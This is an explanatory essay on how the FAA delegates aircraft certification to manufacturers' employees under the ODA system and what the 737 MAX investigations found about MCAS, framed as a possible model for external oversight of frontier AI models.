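# Aviation's delegated certification as a model for AI oversight

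## How the FAA has manufacturers' employees certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has to approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The agency has far too few engineers to answer all the technical questions about a modern airliner, and for about a century the government has let people outside government answer some of them on its behalf. Under the current system, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), employees of a manufacturer such as Boeing check their own company's designs for the FAA.

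A similar shortage has appeared in artificial intelligence. Few people outside the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have both the skill and the access to judge the models' risks. The companies' own staff do most of the reviewing today. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also tests some frontier models, as do external evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the developer that test a model or examine the developer's safety work. An external evaluator who works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff, is called an embedded evaluator. None of these reviewers issues anything like an aircraft certificate.

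### Statute, regulation and order

Congress gave the FAA the power to delegate certification in section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Issuance of certificates*). The head of the FAA (the Administrator) may delegate matters related to the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, as well as the issuing of the certificate itself, to "a qualified private person" or an employee whom that person supervises. A private person or organisation that receives such a delegation is called a designee. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason. It can also reconsider a designee's decision, either on its own initiative or at the request of someone the decision affects, and must change or reverse the decision if the Administrator finds it unreasonable or unwarranted.

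The FAA used this power to create the ODA by regulation, in Subpart D of Part 183 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) contains the current text. The ODA holder is the organisation that receives the authorisation. The ODA unit is a group of two or more people inside that organisation who do the delegated work, and each of them is a unit member. Reports on the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed in 2018 and 2019, often call unit members "authorized representatives".

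A company qualifies if it has the facilities, the staff and enough experience of both the work and the FAA's procedures. The FAA must also find a need for the delegation before it authorises the company, and *Become an ODA*, its page for applicants, warns that the agency will not accept every qualified organisation.

Each holder works under a procedures manual, which the FAA approves before it grants the authorisation. The unit may perform only the functions listed in that manual. The manual must also set out how the company appoints and trains unit members, how it audits the unit, which records it keeps and how it deals with the FAA. If the company changes its staff, facilities or structure in a way that may affect the unit's ability to perform a function, the unit must stop performing that function until the FAA approves the change.

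The detailed procedures are one level lower, in Order 8100.15C, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), issued on 1 October 2025. FAA orders instruct the agency's own staff, and this one also instructs ODA holders. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the programme, explained that putting the specifics in orders would let the agency expand or revise the programme without further rulemaking. Much of the division of labour between the FAA and a manufacturer is therefore agency policy, which the FAA can change on its own.

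### From individual designees to the company's unit

According to the FAA, private individuals have examined, tested and inspected aircraft for the federal government since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, set up programmes to appoint individuals as Designated Engineering Representatives, Designated Manufacturing Inspection Representatives and Designated Pilot Examiners, among other roles. Some were independent consultants and others worked for the manufacturers whose products they checked, so engineers were acting for the government while drawing a company salary long before the ODA existed.

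In the 1950s the aircraft industry outgrew the agency's staff, and the government began to delegate to organisations as well. The first such programme, Delegation Option Authorization, covered makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Others followed piecemeal. One in the 1960s let repair stations and airlines issue supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing design. Another in 1978 covered data for major repairs, and a third in the 1980s covered airworthiness inspections.

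The 2005 rule replaced all four programmes with the ODA. The main reason the FAA gave was that the industry's needs were growing faster than the agency's resources. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, had reported that certification work had grown fivefold over fifty years. The FAA still gives this reason, in almost the same words, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026), its guide to the newest kind of ODA, which is for organisations that certify pilots and mechanics.

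The FAA appoints individual designees and decides whether to renew their appointments. During the consultation on the 2005 rule, International Aero Engines and United Technologies asked whether it would do the same for unit members. The FAA answered that it did not regard itself as appointing unit members and would not renew them; the company would assess them periodically instead.

Piper, Boeing and the Aerospace Industries Association objected to any FAA review of individual members. They argued that it contradicted the scheme's "systems approach", under which the agency would supervise an organisation's procedures and performance instead of managing each person. The FAA settled on a staged arrangement. A company would submit the names of proposed members, and the agency could object before the company fully evaluated them. The FAA would keep reviewing a company's choices until the company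 had shown that it could pick qualified people. The agency expected that experienced companies might then choose members without any FAA review of the individual's qualifications.

One commenter predicted that this approach would bring less specific technical oversight and, in time, less safety. The FAA disagreed, arguing that managing one organisation takes less effort than managing many of its employees separately, which frees FAA staff for more critical work. The change also put the company between the FAA and the engineer. The FAA had picked individual designees itself, but with an ODA it relies on the company's ability to pick people with sound judgement. The law firm Adams and Reese, in *Organization Designation Authorization*, describes the tasks of ODA unit members and individual designees as similar in practice; the difference is that unit members report directly to the organisation,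 while individual designees report to the FAA.

The FAA has since taken back some control over which employees do this work at companies that certify whole aircraft designs. After Congress tightened the law in 2020, the FAA (2024) drafted a new order under which it would approve those companies' selections itself. At most other holders of delegated authority, the FAA's review of new members normally ends two years after the first authorisation, according to its 2026 guide.

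### One design feature on its way to a type certificate

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Suppose a manufacturer wants one for a new airliner that uses a new computer to control its wing flaps.

The company applies to the FAA, which sets the certification basis, the list of regulations that the design must meet. These are generally the regulations in force on the date of the application. If the flap computer has a novel feature that existing regulations do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it and adds them to the list. The computer must meet the general requirement for aircraft systems, under which a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. It must also meet regulations on lightning, wiring and the strength of the parts that hold it in place.

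Next the company writes a certification plan, which states how the company intends to show that the design meets each requirement, whether by analysis, laboratory test, inspection or flight test, and which documents it will deliver. The plan includes a compliance checklist. ODA holders once had to name the unit members involved on that checklist, but a 2014 amendment let them supply other information instead, according to the change notes in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2018), the predecessor of the present order.

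The FAA reviews the plan and decides which compliance findings to make itself (retained items) and which to leave to unit members (delegated items). It is more likely to retain an item that is novel or where failure would have serious consequences. For the flap computer, the FAA might retain the system safety assessment, which analyses how the computer can fail, how likely each failure is and what would happen to the aircraft. It might delegate the finding that the computer's housing withstands vibration. Routine jobs include approving burn tests on materials, which the FAA cited in 2005 as an example of limited and repetitive work.

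The choice of which items to delegate affects how much of the design the government's engineers will see more than any other decision does. The FAA has to make this choice early, when the manufacturer knows far more about the flap computer than the agency does, and it relies largely on the manufacturer's description. If the description is incomplete, the FAA may delegate an item that it would otherwise have kept. It can withdraw the delegation at any time, but only if it learns of the mistake.

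The company's engineers then do the analyses and tests to produce a showing of compliance, which is the applicant's evidence that the design meets a requirement. A compliance finding is a separate, formal decision that one part of the design meets one requirement of the regulations. For a retained item, an FAA engineer makes the finding. For a delegated item, a unit member examines the evidence, asks for more if it falls short, and makes the finding on the FAA's behalf. In that case the showing and the finding are both made inside the same company, and the finding adds assurance only if the unit member is free to refuse to make it.

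This second look does not always happen. In 2016 the FAA amended its order so that design approvals could be based on the applicant's showing of compliance instead of specific approvals by unit members. A similar programme still exists. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), which explains the changes in the current order, calls it Recognition of Applicant Showings of Compliance and describes it as an application of the agency's risk-based approach.

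Once the findings are complete, the unit can draft the type certificate data sheet, a summary of the approved design and its operating limits, and submit the data package that supports certification. According to Adams and Reese's description of the procedure under the previous order, the FAA reviews the package, assesses the unit's work, and issues the type certificate only if it agrees with the unit's conclusions. Under the regulation in the eCFR, no unit member may issue a certificate or other approval until the FAA has made all the findings it reserved for itself.

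The FAA can withhold its concurrence, but it can hardly conduct a second full review. It delegates findings because it is short of engineers, so its concurrence on the delegated items depends mostly on its confidence in the unit.

### The certificate for each finished aircraft

A manufacturer may build thousands of aircraft under one type certificate. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

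A company with the relevant ODA cannot issue an original type certificate, but according to Adams and Reese it can issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The person who approves a new airliner for the government just before delivery may therefore work for the company that built it.

An inspector compares a physical aircraft with a design that the FAA has already approved, and looks for wrong parts, missing fasteners or unfinished work. The engineer who makes a compliance finding decides whether the design itself is good enough. An inspector's mistake usually endangers one aircraft, whereas a mistaken compliance finding affects every aircraft of the type. The record-keeping rules in the eCFR also distinguish between the two jobs. An ODA holder must keep the data behind a design approval for as long as its ODA lasts, and the data behind an ordinary airworthiness certificate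 for two years. Because the jobs are separate, a manufacturer's unit can go on making findings about new designs when the FAA stops the manufacturer from issuing airworthiness certificates.

### Employed by the company, acting for the FAA

The ODA holder employs and pays the unit members. It selects them, subject to any required FAA review or approval, and must have procedures in its manual for removing them. When the FAA's overseers find that a member performs poorly, they record the deficiency and require the holder to correct it, rather than dealing with the member directly, according to the FAA's 2026 guide. As a heavier sanction, the FAA can suspend or terminate the holder's whole authorisation for any reason, and the holder cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent body that investigates accidents.

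In law, however, a member doing delegated work owes a duty to the FAA. Designees are "representatives of the Administrator" under Part 183, and the FAA wrote in 2005 that they are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them". They must follow the agency's policies and directives and work with the same care, diligence and judgement that the FAA would use. A unit member who accepts a weak analysis of the flap computer because the project is running late fails in that duty.

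A unit member may also hold an ordinary company job. Adams and Reese call this "not unusual", and say that members "ultimately answer to the FAA when they are wearing ODA hats". To deal with this conflict, the regulation requires the employer, as ODA holder, to give unit members enough authority to do the work and to ensure that neither conflicting duties nor "other interference" affects it. Senior managers sign a memorandum of understanding accepting that the company and its unit will act in the public interest in aviation safety when they do delegated work. Unit members take training on interference and must report any they experience.

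They can take such a report to the FAA or to the ODA administrator, the company employee who runs the unit. The administrator usually passes messages between the unit and the agency, but the law now requires a way for members to speak to FAA staff directly, and the FAA (2022) has set out procedures for this. The FAA's previous order required an administrator to have at least five years' experience of working with the agency on similar projects, and to report to a manager senior enough to protect the unit from pressure from elsewhere in the company. Most of these protections therefore depend first on the company's own management, which also decides unit members' pay and promotion.

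### The FAA's oversight team

The FAA forms an Organization Management Team for each holder, made up of FAA specialists with experience of the unit's functions. The team reviews and approves changes to the procedures manual and checks that the company proposes suitable people for the unit. It reads the company's reports of its work and the results of its internal audits, follows up corrective actions, carries out surveillance, and handles renewal, suspension and termination. A headquarters group, established in 2019 according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, keeps practice consistent between teams and leaves them to supervise individual holders.

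A team mainly checks whether the unit follows its approved procedures and how well it performs its delegated functions. Team members review samples of project data, approvals and records, and observe unit members at work. The FAA changed how it decides the amount of surveillance when it introduced Order 8100.15C. It replaced periodic audits of the whole organisation with checks spread through the year, within a surveillance window of one to four years. The window's length depends on the company's past performance and the complexity of its authorisation.

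The minimum number of checks for each delegated function comes from a standard formula that calculates risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. FAA staff have assigned each function a severity. To represent likelihood, they count the company's open corrective actions that it has not yet carried out, giving more weight to those for systemic problems. A multiplier equal to 10 to 40 per cent of the number of unit members who perform the function then raises the minimum for larger companies.

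A weakness of the likelihood measure is that open corrective actions show only how promptly a company repairs faults that somebody has already found. If a unit member wrongly approves the flap computer's safety assessment and no auditor notices, the error leads to no corrective action, and the formula calls for no extra checks. The new order also no longer requires the team's engineers to carry out surveillance on site. The team may do more than the minimum, and the FAA can still inspect a holder's premises, products and records at any time and for any reason.

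### What the FAA cannot delegate

The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, however good a company's record is. Only the FAA issues an original type certificate or an original production certificate, which authorises a manufacturer to produce aircraft to an approved design. It alone sets the certification basis, writes special conditions and grants exemptions, since these acts determine which rules apply. It also makes the findings it has not delegated. Since December 2020, section 44702(d) has also limited delegation for large aeroplanes. If the failure of a design feature could have catastrophic or hazardous results, the FAA may not delegate the compliance findings or the review of the safety assessment until it has itself reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Routine tasks are exempt from this limit.

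These limits differ in strength. The U.S. Code permits the Administrator to delegate issuing certificates as well as the tests that precede it, and Part 183 allows the FAA to give an ODA holder any function within that power that it considers appropriate. During the 2005 consultation, a commenter asked the FAA to list the inherently governmental functions it could never delegate. The FAA declined, replying that its regulations define only what designees may do. The rule that a manufacturer may not issue its own original type certificate therefore comes from the FAA's order, which the FAA could rewrite. Only Congress can lift the 2020 restriction, but even under that restriction the FAA may leave the findings to the manufacturer's employees once it has validated the human-factors assumptions behind a critical feature.

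## What the 737 MAX investigations found

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model the FAA had certified in March 2017. The agency grounded the model three days after the second crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada.

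On each flight, a sensor on the left side of the fuselage gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. This triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a new function in the flight control computer. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, and forced the nose down. It did so more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, while the pilots struggled to bring the nose back up. The Lion Air aircraft had behaved the same way the day before. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain left that step out of the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

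Two investigations produced most of the public detail on how MCAS passed certification. The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, which wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team had about five months and spent two weeks of that time on certification documents held by Boeing. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its tone is more accusing, but the staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, including many internal Boeing emails and presentations. The Transportation Department's Inspector General also investigated, and published a timeline without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) and a fuller report in February 2021.

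### MCAS from first design to certification

Because the FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, Boeing applied in June 2012 for an amended type certificate, which approves changes to an existing design. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

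MCAS at first operated only at high speed. It was meant to help the MAX meet the handling requirements in a windup turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. MCAS moved the stabiliser to change the force the pilot felt in the control column. Airliners seldom make such turns with passengers aboard, so this version of MCAS would seldom have acted in service.

In November 2012 Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. A company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the condition "catastrophic". The following June, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the Speed Trim System, an existing 737 function. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

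Flight tests then exposed a second handling problem. With the Speed Trim System alone, the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it slowed towards a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. To fix this, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign in March 2016. In his letter to the FAA, Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

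Teal later told the House committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he had not known that MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in the simulator. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

After redesigning MCAS, Boeing did not re-evaluate it or analyse how single and multiple failures would affect it. On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, but that a pilot who fought MCAS could eventually have the stabiliser far out of position.

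The FAA issued the amended certificate on 8 March 2017. By then, MCAS could activate repeatedly and at low speed based on readings from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. FAA (2021), the agency's review of Boeing's fixes after the crashes, lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

### Did the certification follow the rules?

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the two senior Republicans on the House committee's aviation side, said in a joint statement published by AJOT that the Inspector General's timeline showed the FAA had followed its process as it then stood, using assumptions that the agency and Boeing must now re-examine. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Inspector General also concluded in 2021 that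 Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes.

The House committee's majority argued instead that if an aircraft type that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was defective. Hart argued more generally that as systems grow more complex and interact in ways nobody foresaw, regulations will not cover every case and compliance will not guarantee safety.

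It is uncertain whether the MAX met every regulation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that Boeing and the FAA had correctly treated the MAX as a changed version of an approved aircraft. But its members asked the FAA to re-examine whether the MAX met three regulations, on stall demonstration, flight guidance and the contents of the flight manual. They could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a stall protection system. If they did, the FAA's guidance would not have allowed a single failure to activate that system.

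One weakness in the rules would have existed no matter who made the compliance findings. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, the review covers the changed parts and the parts that the change affects, but the rule did not require a new review of parts that the change depends on. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing had not altered them and MCAS did not affect them. An FAA engineer who followed the same rule could also have missed this dependence.

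The other findings describe five kinds of failure: fragmented information, late changes that were not reviewed again, the delegation of a novel item, untested assumptions, and deceit. Delegation played a different role in each.

### Fragmented information

Boeing's documents for the MAX were mostly revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them, with its purpose in one place and its connections to other systems elsewhere. The company also briefed separate groups within the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but its staff struggled to recognise what the system meant for the aircraft as a whole. FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents submitted for certification which signals MCAS used, how it was built or how far it could move the stabiliser.

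Internal Boeing documents called coordination sheets held the full hazard analysis and its assumptions, while the FAA received a summary. The result of the 2012 simulator test appeared in at least six coordination sheets between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the House committee that it had found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, and that it had no obligation to do so.

Investigators divide the blame differently. The Inspector General's 2020 timeline emphasized Boeing's failure to give the FAA documents about changes to MCAS, including the large increase in its ability to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). In 2021 the Inspector General gave more attention to gaps in communication and to the FAA's own guidance, which dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments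 of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, as AVweb reported. The House committee's staff blamed both Boeing, for withholding information, and the FAA, for asking too few questions and communicating badly between its own offices.

Delegation made the fragmentation worse but did not cause it. A manufacturer that revises old documents will scatter information even if government engineers read every page. Under the ODA, however, a unit member inside Boeing who had access to the company's detailed analysis could approve a document on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA's engineers could settle for the summary. A government engineer who had to make the finding personally would have had more reason to ask for the detailed analysis.

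### Late changes that escaped fresh review

The low-speed redesign of MCAS came almost four years after Boeing's application and a year before certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary system safety assessment to describe the redesign. Boeing revised the later safety documents inconsistently. An FAA engineer who read the plans in late 2016 would have found a description of the older, milder version of MCAS.

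Boeing also did not submit the hazard and preliminary safety information until the project reached type inspection authorization, the step at which the FAA clears an aircraft for official inspections and flight tests. The team believed that by then the FAA could no longer influence the design of MCAS. It recommended that applicants report any change in a system's function as early as possible, whatever hazard rating they first give it. If reporting depended on that rating, a company might classify a change as minor early on and not report it to the regulator.

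The FAA relied on outdated information when it agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Hours after Boeing approved the redesign of MCAS internally, it asked the FAA to let it delete references to the system from the Flight Crew Operations Manual, which airlines' pilots use to learn an aircraft's systems and procedures. According to the House committee, the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. As far as they knew when they approved the deletion, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres.

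Delegation was not the root of this failure, since any regulator can miss a change that an applicant fails to report, but it did remove a safeguard. The MAX project had no reliable step that made the FAA reconsider its early choice of retained items when the design changed. An FAA engineer still working on the MCAS safety assessment in 2016 might have come across the redesign in the course of the job, as unit members did.

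### Delegation of a novel item

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit, and later delegated more that it had originally kept. The team had not surveyed every ODA, but noted that the FAA did not appear to delegate plans as a general practice. A unit that accepts a certification plan has a say in how compliance is shown as well as in the result.

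The FAA also shifted individual findings to Boeing. It initially retained the system safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated them. The 40 per cent figure counts plans, which differ greatly in importance, so it would be weak evidence about safety if the delegated plans covered only routine work. The transfer of the MCAS documents is stronger evidence, because MCAS was safety-critical and the FAA had once thought the documents worth retaining.

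MCAS also used the stabiliser for a new purpose, to change how the control column felt, and this should have attracted attention. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim an aircraft, balancing it so that they need not keep pushing or pulling on the column. The team thought that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if it had known the details. An issue paper is a formal document in which the agency and the applicant settle how to deal with an unusual feature. It would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that pilots move with the column to raise or lower the nose.

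Boeing had already put a system called MCAS on a tanker based on its 767, which could have made the 737 version look familiar. The team thought the differences in function and construction warranted presenting the MAX system to the FAA as new. It could not establish how the people involved had chosen which items to bring to the FAA's attention. Authorities in other countries publish criteria for this choice, typically based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience with it.

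Delegation was a direct cause here. The FAA delegated the review of the system it most needed to examine, and the team's members believed that FAA involvement "would likely have resulted in design changes that would have improved safety". The FAA's engineers might still have missed the flaw, because the office that supervised Boeing was short of experienced specialists, and some of its specialists had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. The team's judgement still carries weight because its members were technical staff from NASA and ten authorities, including the FAA itself.

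The investigators disagreed about how far delegation in general was to blame. The House committee's staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that a high level of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, and an official panel that examined the certification also defended the practice. But the House staff and the Joint Authorities Technical Review both found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to supervise the people reviewing it.

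### Untested assumptions

Boeing's case for MCAS depended on what pilots would do if it activated by mistake. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot needs one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing, like other applicants, used this as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

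which a pilot should be able to overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face more than twice as much movement. The force needed to turn the stabiliser back by hand, with a wheel in the cockpit, also rises as the aircraft speeds up and as the stabiliser moves further out of position.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second response time. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. FAA studies of private pilots had recorded reaction times of many seconds and sometimes minutes, and a NASA study found that qualified airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. Unlike a test pilot, the crew of a passenger flight doesn't know which fault is coming or what to do about it.

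Another test used a slower stabiliser movement than MCAS could produce. To check that the aircraft stayed controllable with the stabiliser out of position, Boeing assumed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, the rate of the main electric trim, for a total of 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, the total would have been 0.81 degrees, or 35 per cent more.

The hazard rating relied on similar reasoning. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and the required probability for a hazardous failure was 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, its safety assessment took credit for the small chance, set at 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time:

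1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

By this calculation, the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the target. The team did not consider this standard industry practice. The 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on handling qualities, where the team believed it was meant to help choose flight tests. The accidents are also evidence against applying the figure to MCAS, since both aircraft were climbing after an ordinary take-off when MCAS forced the nose down.

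A catastrophic rating would have forced Boeing to justify or abandon its reliance on one sensor, because the regulations do not let a single fault cause a catastrophic failure. The lower rating depended on the belief that pilots would react quickly enough. That belief rested on an unsupported reaction time, which helped to make a dangerous design acceptable.

In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board issued safety recommendations that identified a related gap in Boeing's simulator tests. The tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the fault that could cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other warnings, and the crews of both flights had to deal with several at once. Boeing never identified MCAS as subject to the regulation on equipment that pilots use, and nobody designed a human-factors test for it.

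Some accounts of the crashes gave more weight to poor maintenance and to the crews. Investigators rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic had supplied as proof of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. Lion Air had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, but the two on flight 610 had about 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. Only the Ethiopian first officer, with 207 hours on 737s, was a novice. Even if better-prepared crews could have saved both aircraft, Boeing's assumptions about pilots had to hold for the ones who would actually fly its planes.

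Delegation was largely incidental to this failure. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, and an FAA engineer would probably have accepted it too. After a twenty-month investigation, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure during the MAX's recertification. Delegation did contribute in one respect, because some of the people acting for the FAA had seen evidence that the four-second assumption was wrong.

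### What unit members knew and did not pass on

At least four unit members knew that the Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in 2012, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing also searched for a record of having shared the coordination sheets and found none, though someone may have mentioned the test in conversation.

A unit member had also agreed in 2013 to the plan to present MCAS as part of the Speed Trim System. The committee had no evidence that this person told the FAA about Boeing's reason for the plan, which was to avoid extra cost and scrutiny.

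Unit members recognised the danger. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". After the test flight of June 2016, a unit member raised concerns about false sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the unit member, whose job was to represent the FAA, did not take them to the agency. The same two faults later brought down both aircraft, beginning with the Lion Air crash more than two years after the test flight.

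The fourth case involved the AOA Disagree alert, a message shown to pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. Boeing had made the alert a standard feature of the MAX. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing noticed this in August 2017. A unit member agreed to postpone the fix until 2020, when the company planned to introduce a new version of the MAX, and did not inform the FAA. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked.

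The alert was not safety-critical, and the regulations did not require it. But once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft Boeing built, as the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, wrote to the committee in 2019. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 MAXs on which the alert did not work.

The committee's staff acknowledged that not all of these failures to inform the FAA broke its rules. In one way that makes them more troubling, because a unit member could follow the rules while the FAA remained unaware of a serious hazard. Some unit members may also have felt unable to speak up, and many reported undue pressure in a 2016 Boeing survey.

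It is hard to say how much delegation contributed to the engineers' silence. Without an ODA, the same engineers would have worked for Boeing and had even less duty to tell the government what they knew. The harm came from the FAA's reliance on them to review the design in its place, because in these cases they did not tell the agency what they saw.

### Deceit about pilot training, and the criminal case

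The FAA's Flight Standardization Board, a panel of agency specialists under the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need for the MAX. The FAA did not delegate this decision. Boeing wanted the board to require only Level B training, which involves no simulator, for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. The company treated this as a design objective and recognised early that MCAS could put it at risk.

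Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required the training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option to buy 191 more, so the total could have reached almost $400 million. This aim also affected the plane's design. In 2013 Boeing's managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

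In March 2016, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, who dealt with the FAA on training, asked to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The redesign had been approved hours earlier, and the House committee's staff could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the request with that approval. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the deletion left the Flight Standardization Board without full knowledge of MCAS and unable to properly assess what training pilots needed.

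In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned that MCAS had been extended to low speed and then misled the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about it. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, and in return the department deferred prosecution.

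This deceit did not depend on delegation, because the FAA had kept the training decision for itself. The board's members were government employees with no stake in Boeing's contract, but they still relied on Boeing for the facts about MCAS. If both have only the applicant's account, a government reviewer is as easy to mislead as a company one. The government reviewer may be easier to mislead, since someone inside the company has other ways to find out. That person may still not object, as the unit member who went along with the Speed Trim label in 2013 shows.

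The investigations also differ on intent. The House committee's staff described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, while the Inspector General's 2021 report attributed the failure mainly to weak guidance, incomplete understanding and poor communication. That report may rest on incomplete evidence, because the Senate Commerce Committee's staff believed that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the Inspector General's review.

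Boeing never stood trial on the criminal charge. Forkner was the only individual charged, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its earlier agreement with the department. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, over the objections of many victims' families, and O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request in November 2025.

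## The case that delegation multiplies scarce reviewers

Delegation still had official defenders after the 737 MAX crashes. In April 2019 Elaine Chao, the US transportation secretary, set up the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of five aviation safety experts whose review included the 737 MAX's certification. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned against dismantling it.

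The members spent about six months talking to FAA staff, Boeing's engineers and test pilots, trade associations and unions. They described their approach as collaborative, did not look for fault and did not evaluate the aircraft. Their endorsement is the judgement of experienced people about a system they knew well, but it is weaker evidence about what went wrong with MCAS than the reviews that examined Boeing's documents.

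### Expertise inside the companies

A manufacturer's engineers know more about their new aircraft than any outsider can. According to the Special Committee, certification experts at the FAA and in industry agree that a system relying only on FAA staff would fall behind the companies. Many FAA engineers have worked in industry, but after some years in government they can lose touch with the latest techniques. Unit members work with those techniques every day and need eight years of increasingly responsible engineering experience to qualify.

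Hiring closes this gap slowly, if at all. The FAA struggles to attract and keep engineers because companies such as Boeing pay more, according to Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*. In fiscal year 2025 the agency hired 60 safety engineers and lost 91, as AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reports.

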